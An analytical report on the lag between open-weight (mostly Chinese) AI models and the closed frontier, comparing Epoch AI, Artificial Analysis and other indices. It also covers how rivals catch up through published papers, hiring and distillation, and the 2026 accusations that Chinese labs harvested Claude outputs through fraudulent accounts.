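Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.17 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on Epoch AI's index, so the first closed model to match it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released five weeks after GPT-4o. If Llama had scored a fifth of a point lower, its lag behind closed models would have been 71 days on both indices.

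R1's score falls between those of o1-preview, released in September 2024, and o1, released that December. OpenAI presumably reached R1's level between the two releases, which would put R1 at least 34 days behind and at most 130. Epoch AI itself never puts China less than four months behind, so it must handle such cases differently.

The estimates of Kimi K3's lag differ partly because Raschka counts from the release of the weights, while Epoch AI's figure starts from the model's launch on 16 July. K3's score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7, which gives a lag of 217 days at the bottom and 84 days at the top. That spread probably overstates the uncertainty, since some errors in the index will affect K3 and its closed rivals alike. One model's lag is therefore a rough figure, and an average over several models is more reliable.

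### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the leading models, or 7 points on its index. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's measurements of the length of task a model completes half the time. Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

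| Date | Who measured | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 3 |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Spring 2026 | A comparison across 17 benchmarks | Open-weight and closed models | 8 to 10 on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |
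| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Open-weight and closed models, Progress Index | 3 |

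Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the October cyber estimate, which is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Chinese models' lag behind American ones is different from open-weight models' lag behind closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 was an American open-weight model, and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. But nearly all of the best open-weight models in 2026 have been Chinese, so the two lags have become hard to tell apart.

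### Public tests and private tests

The largest difference in the table comes from a single study, the comparison across 17 benchmarks. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. The recent gaps were four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

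The likeliest explanation is that developers of open-weight models train for public tests, either deliberately or because the questions end up in their training data. They needn't copy the questions. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and reward the model for doing well on them. On their own set of tests, Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still prefers Fable for daily work. (They put this partly down to Anthropic's better products.)

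The private figure may be too high, though. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access may have helped its models pass thresholds early. The true gap on unfamiliar problems is probably longer than public tests suggest, but eight to ten months isn't a firm estimate.

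### Different skills, different lags

AISI found that the lag in hacking ability depended on the test. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and allowed five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

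This fits the idea that followers are further behind on long tasks, where small errors add up. But AISI has far fewer ranges than short tasks and considers the range results weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

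The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at release, but that the strongest closed American models were still significantly better. AISI's result is consistent with this, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from November and February, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. The lag of four to seven months can't be used to predict how long an open-weight model will need to match those two.

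Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post, found that open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two months behind on coding, while their lag on most other tests had grown moderately. An index that gives more weight to coding will therefore show open-weight models catching up faster.

The lag also depends on the hardware. Mozilla measured open-weight models through online services, where they can run on as many chips as they need. Its chart shows that the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. For a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, the lag is much longer than 4.4 months.

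### When the ruler changes

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests in its index, because a test stops separating models once the best ones answer nearly every question correctly. According to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, version 4.0 dropped three tests that top models had largely mastered. The same gap between models looks small on an old test, where the leader has little room left to improve, and large on a new, harder one.

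Two pairs of models show the effect:

| Leader and follower | Index | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | Artificial Analysis, June 2026 | 55 | 43 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 158.7 | 151.0 | 7.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
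| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled, although neither model had changed. Comparing the April and June gaps would therefore wrongly suggest that Moonshot had suddenly fallen behind. The gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also doubled when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3. Raschka (2026) avoids this problem in his gallery of models by storing the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately.

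Percentages are even less reliable. Kimi K3 is 12% below Fable 5 on the September version of the Artificial Analysis index, 5% below on the July version and 3% below on Epoch AI's index. The last figure is small mainly because Epoch AI's scale has no meaningful zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could have chosen 30 and 50, which would have made the same gap a larger percentage. Mozilla's announcement in July that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed to "just 3%" was therefore little guide to how far behind open models were. The Progress Index has the same problem. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 is 8% lower than Claude Fable 5.2's 368, but readers can judge the size of that difference only from the lag of 93 days.

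Lags measured in months can also mislead, because the leader's pace changes. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a four-month lag covers more than twice as much improvement as it did before.

Finally, people count lags from release dates, but labs hold finished models back, so a lab that spends longer on safety tests looks less far ahead than it is. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5 to the public.

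### Has catch-up time halved with each era?

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and use a different set of tests for each, because they think a single index can't cover all three when each benchmark suits the models of its time. They argue that in every era one lab makes a breakthrough and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Open-weight models, they report, took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

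In the early scaling era, no open-weight model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo on their tests until Llama 3.1 405B did in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The reasoning era began with o1-preview in September 2024, and an updated version of DeepSeek R1 caught up after 8.5 months. The agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed that model after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 passed it after six months.

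Cloutier and colleagues ran most of the tests themselves, with the settings users would have had at the time, and tested both models where the choice of leader was debatable. But there are only three catch-up times, and even if they were unrelated to the era, they would come out in falling order one time in six. With GPT-5.2 as the leader, the last drop is from 8.5 months to six, well short of a halving.

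The choice of starting model matters a great deal as well. Epoch AI's index covers all three eras, so it offers a check with the same ruler throughout:

| Era | Leader | First to match it on Epoch AI's index | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.3 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.1 | 4.4 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |

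(The last row treats Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max as a closed model, like its earlier Qwen3-Max.)

On this index, catch-up time fell sharply once, between 2023 and early 2025, and hasn't fallen since. That drop depends on starting the early era with GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues start with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on this index Llama 2 had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 version five weeks after that version's release. But on their own tests, Llama 2 was far behind, scoring 39.9 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7.

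R1 is the other source of disagreement. Cloutier and colleagues scored the original R1 12 points below o1-preview, so they counted the May update as the model that caught up, which adds four months to the lead in the reasoning era. Epoch AI's index puts the original R1 ahead of o1-preview. Without those four months, the lead does not halve between the second era and the third.

Followers catch up with a new kind of model faster than they did in 2023, but the evidence doesn't show that the time they take is steadily halving. If it were, an open-weight model should match the first model of the next era within about three months. Even that wouldn't mean catching the leader, which could soon release a newer model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

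### Who has held first place

The same Epoch AI data show how often the leader changes. The record starts with GPT-4, which Epoch AI considers the first true frontier model in the set, and ends on 1 September 2026.

| Company in first place | From | Days | Model that took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo |
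| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 so far | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI was first for 81% of the period, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. OpenAI lost the lead repeatedly but regained it every time. Later in September it took the lead back with GPT-6 Astra, so no rival had yet stayed ahead of it for much more than three months.

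Many of these changes are too small to be sure of. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8, while the 90% ranges for these models are several points wide. Only one of the nine changes put the new leader's whole range above the old leader's score and range. That was in September 2024, when o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. (Overlapping ranges don't prove that two models are equal, but they make it unwise to read much into a lead of a few weeks.)

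Indices also differ on which model ranks first. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index but tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index.

### A firm, a few firms and a country

No company has kept an unbroken lead for more than 352 days, and since early 2024 none has managed more than 216. The leads of the small group and of the United States have lasted much longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have produced every record-setting model since March 2023, and no Chinese model has ever been first on this index. Because all three companies are American, the country's lead survives each time one of them overtakes another. (Earlier editions of Epoch AI's data credited some of Google's models to Britain as well.)

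The US lead over China has ranged from four to 14 months. It was probably longest in the spring of 2024, when DeepSeek-V2, then one of the best Chinese models, still scored below GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old.

A lab can fall out of the small leading group more easily than the group's record suggests. In mid-August 2026, Google's best public model on Epoch AI's index was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 157.1 points. Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched a month earlier, had 157.3. For a short time, only OpenAI and Anthropic were measurably ahead of the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a similar picture on its own index in July. The top three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, were within three points of one another, and six labs had scored above 50, up from two in early June. By November, Google was back near the top with Gemini 4.

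China leads the United States among models that anyone can download, although the United States leads when closed models are included. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the Progress Index, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A customer choosing a supplier may reasonably conclude that no company's lead is worth paying much for, because a rival will probably match it within months. A government using the same table to compare countries would reach a different conclusion.

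### Is the gap widening?

Estimates disagree on whether the gap is growing, shrinking or flat. The comparison across 17 benchmarks found that it had been growing since January 2025. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024 and then shrank to between two and three and a half months. Doubleword's average was flat at just under five months.

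The first two results depend heavily on where the trend starts. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 25 days later, on 20 January 2025. V3 had the widest gap in yaroslavvb's data, while R1 came out when the gap in the 17-benchmark comparison was smallest. A trend line that starts at V3 will therefore tend to show the gap shrinking, and one that starts at R1 will tend to show it growing.

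It is better to look at what happened afterwards. Ten open-weight models set a new open-weight record on Epoch AI's index between R1 and September 2026. Their lags at release, by the rule used above, were:

| Model | Released | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (May update) | May 2025 | 162 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 166 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 204 |
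| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 229 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 173 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 140 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 153 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 210 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 133 |

The first five average 172 days and the last five 162, which is no real change. The overall average is about five and a half months, longer than Epoch AI's own estimates of three and four months, which come from earlier editions of the index and may treat near-ties differently.

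These lags are measured at the moment of release, when followers appear closest to the leaders. On the same scores, the nine closed records from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 stood for an average of 211 days, or about seven months, before an open-weight model matched them. That is a fairer estimate of how long a leader has a capability to itself. It also fits Epoch AI's 8-point gap, which would take about seven months to cross at 14 points a year.

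More recent figures are mildly encouraging for followers. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind. K3.1 Pro also passed Claude Fable 5 within 148 days of that model's release, faster than the seven-month average, though on a different index. Mozilla's fit implies that followers are gaining quickly. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, and open-weight models gain 0.075 of a doubling each month, so at these rates they would draw level in about 11 months, around August 2027.

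That forecast deserves little confidence. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy. Extrapolations of this kind also have a poor record. Doubleword's post took its title from a trend that projected open-weight models would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, though Doubleword warned that other ways of measuring gave no such date. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier.

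The gap in general ability between public models doesn't seem to have widened by early December 2026. It has stayed at roughly three to six months since mid-2025, with longer gaps on private tests and some long tasks. However, almost all of this evidence comes from models trained before the November chip rule and before the leading labs had done much to block distillation. If those measures work, the effect should appear in 2027 models.

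Better data could settle the question fairly cheaply. An independent tester would need a fixed set of private tasks, including long ones, and would run every leading model on them within days of its release, with the same tools and budget. When the tasks became too easy and had to be replaced, the tester would also run the older models on the new tasks, so that the change of tasks did not itself alter the measured gaps between models. Labs would also have to disclose when they finished training each model, which would show whether a lag had shortened because the follower was faster or because the leader was waiting longer to release.

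The tester should also count records that no open-weight model has matched yet, because an average of completed gaps leaves them out. On 1 September, 180 days after GPT-5.4 Pro's release, no open-weight model had reached its score on Epoch AI's index. The record to watch now is Claude Fable 5.2's 368 on the Progress Index. If an open-weight model reaches that score by the spring of 2027, the gap is holding steady or shrinking, but if none has by that autumn, the gap has almost certainly widened.

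## How rivals catch up

Open-weight models have recently taken about seven months, on average, to match a record-setting closed model. During that time, rivals make some of the same advances themselves and learn others from the leader. They can read what it publishes, work out a method once they know it works, hire people who know it, or distil the leader's models. Rivals gain something different from each of these, but they still have to get chips elsewhere.

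### An illustration of copying

Suppose a leader has just made an advance that five rivals also want. Each would find it alone at a rate of once in 24 months, so the first of the five succeeds after 24 / 5 = 4.8 months on average. Now suppose each can also copy the leader, at a rate of once in 12 months. The two rates add up:

1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8

Each rival now needs 8 months on average, and the first of the five succeeds after 8 / 5 = 1.6 months. Four are then still trying, so the next success takes another 8 / 4 = 2 months, and so on until the last rival, which needs another 8 months.

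| Rival to get the advance | Months, working alone | Months, with copying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Second | 10.8 | 3.6 |
| Third | 18.8 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Last | 54.8 | 18.3 |

The rates in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows how a leader can lose sole possession of an idea within weeks, even though a typical rival needs months to catch up and the unluckiest needs a year and a half.

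Several of the assumptions fail in practice. Rivals don't search independently, and when one publishes its findings, the rest speed up. A rival also can't start copying until it knows there is something to copy, and then it has to train a model. If training takes three months, the first rival matches the leader's advance after 4.6 months and the last after about 21. The leader will probably have made other advances by then.

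Rivals also work at different speeds. If one of the five has few chips and works at a tenth of the others' rate, it takes 80 months on average to catch up, so the last rival catches up after more than six years. The first still catches up after about two months. A shortage of chips can therefore leave some followers far behind without protecting the leader from its nearest rivals.

### Reading what is published

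The spread of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, shows what rivals can get from a paper. OpenAI described the model's design and size in May 2020 but did not release its weights. Its researchers had published the scaling laws behind the model four months earlier, so rivals also had reason to expect it to work. According to a study of how GPT-3 spread, the South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a comparable model, a year after GPT-3. Researchers outside the companies had to wait until May 2022, when Meta offered them the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

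By then developers had built nine other models of this kind, none an exact copy of GPT-3. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher were larger, for example, and DeepMind's Chinchilla made better use of its training compute. Developers that could afford to replicate GPT-3 usually chose to build a better model instead.

The study found that no major algorithmic problems remained after the GPT-3 paper was published. Compute was the largest obstacle, making up an estimated 87% of the combined cost of compute and salaries (90% interval 64 to 98%). Successful developers had roughly $1 million to $10 million to spend on it. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3, couldn't get enough chips.

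Engineering skill came next. A paper describes the design that worked, but it rarely explains how the developers cleaned the data, which settings ruined a run or how they kept hundreds of chips working together when some failed. One researcher interviewed for the study said a lab needs enough compute to train the model several times, because the first attempt will probably fail. Apart from one crowd-sourced project whose team size is hard to determine, only teams of ten or more succeeded.

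Rivals gradually gained some of this know-how from shared tools and data. Each public dataset, smaller model or piece of training software made the next large model easier to build, even while the largest models stayed closed.

The study's best guess is that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have taken six months to get as far, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This estimate, a judgement based partly on conversations with three people who had worked on large language models, implies that publication saved rivals a useful but limited amount of time. OpenAI could also have had the GPT-3 paper ready about four months sooner, so it delayed its rivals but kept nothing secret permanently.

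### Knowing that a method works

A rival can learn from a success that nobody has explained. Suppose a lab has ten ideas for improving a model, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. Finding the right one will take 5.5 months on average. If a competitor's product narrows the options to two, the average falls to 1.5 months. A visible success also persuades managers to put more people and chips on the problem. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible.

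AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a good test because outsiders had only an outline to work from. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 and published the full method on 15 July 2021. On the same day, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, its own system for the task. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences, used attention and had a part that handled shapes in three dimensions. It didn't know the exact design, what the system was trained to optimize or which training techniques had mattered most.

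Academics came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in about seven months with RoseTTAFold. On a 100-point measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 and AlphaFold 2 about 90, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. RoseTTAFold used only about half as much training compute, so missing know-how may not explain the whole gap.

For language models, the main case is DeepSeek's R1, which followed OpenAI's o1. When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September 2024, rivals learned that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and that the results improved with more training and more time to think. They did not learn which tasks or rewards OpenAI had used. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks later and released R1 in January 2025. It had found that simply rewarding a strong base model for correct answers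 that a program could check greatly improved the model's reasoning.

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. But Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, working out the basic idea took little of that time.

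OpenAI also had a head start that these dates leave out. News outlets first reported on a secret project called Q*, apparently a forerunner of o1, in November 2023. Rivals can infer little from a success they have barely heard of, so a lab can delay their catching up in this way by keeping quiet, but only for as long as it can do without releasing the product.

R1 doesn't clearly show that a lab can catch up by inference alone, though, because DeepSeek may have had more direct help. Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled the models behind ChatGPT. DeepSeek didn't answer Mint's emails.

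### Hiring people who know the method

New staff can bring know-how that papers omit. Someone who has worked on a successful training run knows which ideas the lab tried and dropped, the early signs of trouble and how large a gain to expect from each step. A former employer can sue over stolen code or documents, but staff who leave still remember which ideas failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, also voids most contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor.

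Private knowledge soon goes out of date. An AI safety researcher outside the labs, who often talks to their staff, guessed that access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing everything semi-public 2.5 months early. Company staff the researcher asked mostly gave similar answers. The guess was about information that helps with safety, and the researcher considered algorithms the least important part of that, so the figure for someone trying to build a rival model could be quite different. If that figure is also close to 2.5 months, private knowledge explains well under half of a seven-month gap.

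To catch up, Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in mid-2025, some at extraordinary pay, for the division that launched Muse Spark about nine months later. Meta has since reached the edge of the leading group. But it already had the chips, and a lab without them would have gained less from the same people.

Staff moves help both leaders and followers. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute, but leading labs also hire researchers from followers, and many from academia. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American labs pay about twice as much. He thinks this is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

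### When help narrows a gap

Ho considers three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods than they do, replicating theirs, and using their models. For each, he asks whether it helps the follower more than the leader. Suppose the leader has 100 units of effective compute and the follower has 10. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, they have 200 and 20, and the gap is still tenfold. If something triples only the follower's efficiency, they have 100 and 30, and the gap shrinks to 3.3-fold.

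A follower could in principle overtake the leader by inventing better methods. A lab with few chips has good reason to try unusual ideas that might save compute, whereas a leader risks far more money if a huge training run fails. But the follower can test fewer ideas and usually can't match the leader's salaries. Ho thinks the leaders are more likely to innovate faster.

Replication helps leaders as well as followers, since leaders read followers' papers and can examine their open models. It is also slow, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader continued to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they have to do most of the research themselves despite copying.

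Economists have found that companies benefit from one another's research. In one estimate cited by Epoch AI, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when others working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value isn't the same as capability, but a benefit of that size seems too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

Using the leader's models is the only route that clearly favours the follower, because the leader has no stronger public model to learn from. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it.

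At the growth rates used earlier, a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of about ten months, and a 3.3-fold gap to about five and a half. Record-setting open-weight models released since R1 have also lagged by about five and a half months on average at release. The match could easily be a coincidence, since the threefold gain is only an example, but the calculation shows that distillation could plausibly account for several months of catch-up.

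### What distillation passes on

In the original sense of the word, a distilled student learns to match the probability that its teacher gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that closed models' services don't reveal enough for this, so outsiders train on the teacher's written answers instead. (Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects blog, helped build Ai2's Olmo 3.)

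DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller Qwen models, using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American school students; MATH, a collection of mostly easier contest problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
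|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model kept 87 to 97% of R1's scores with about a twentieth of its total parameters. The smallest still did well on MATH, but its AIME score was nearly two thirds lower than R1's. Its GPQA score was only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing.

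Scores fall as the models get smaller partly because a small network can store fewer of the facts that GPQA requires. AIME problems need longer chains of reasoning, and a small model makes more mistakes along the way. The students also started from different base models. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen was weaker than the larger Qwen models before it was trained on R1's answers, so the drop isn't entirely due to the limits of distillation.

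How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 cut pretraining compute several-fold as measured by GPQA, and at least a hundredfold as measured by MATH. Broader comparisons point to several-fold savings. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training method. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI presumably distilled, preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are often worse at recalling facts, and Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

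A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, because its model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. Interconnects adds that answers from some teacher models make a student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so working out how to use teachers' answers is itself a research problem.

Lambert thinks a student model can surpass its teacher. He believes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet learned from versions of the larger Opus and was still the company's best model for a time. A student can combine the teacher's answers with better data or training of its own. Distillation might therefore bring a trailing lab close enough to take the lead with an idea of its own.

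### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US Congress accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free ride" on American labs' work, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use.

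In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese labs of further campaigns, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It gave these minimum counts:

| Lab | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
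| Z.ai | Not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count given |

The labs mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Some labs also used Claude to grade their own models' answers, and Alibaba used it for research on network design. A follower can thus benefit from access to a leader's model even without training on its answers.

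Anthropic concluded that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that people were therefore wrong to take those advances as proof that chip controls don't work. Anthropic supports the controls and competes with these labs, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Only Anthropic has the account records for Claude.

Lambert was more sceptical. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model. He estimated that the other two labs had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and agreed that this much could noticeably improve post-training. (Ai2 used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples for Olmo 3.) But he doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in the labs' post-training, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months.

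"Negligible" may be too strong for DeepSeek, because 150,000 exchanges is almost a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. A set that size could improve one narrow skill. In September, Anthropic reported significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than these labs had collected, but it didn't publish how large they were.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a lab benefits. From May to July, Anthropic counted over six times as many exchanges from Alibaba as from Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the best open-weight model. Anthropic can't count exchanges it failed to detect or what the labs took from other companies' models, and Moonshot may have used its data better.

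### The replies

None of the three labs had publicly answered Anthropic's February accusation when TechInformed reported on it. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

The argument over distillation intensified after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* also described a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no good evidence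 for the charge and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

A model that calls itself Claude has probably trained on text from Claude, but that text may have come from chatbot answers people posted online rather than from a secret campaign. Other researchers look for words that a model uses unusually often, and their results suggest DeepSeek switched from learning from OpenAI's models to learning from Google's. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on data from DeepSeek's.

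Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot launched K3. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in post-training, but hardly in pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

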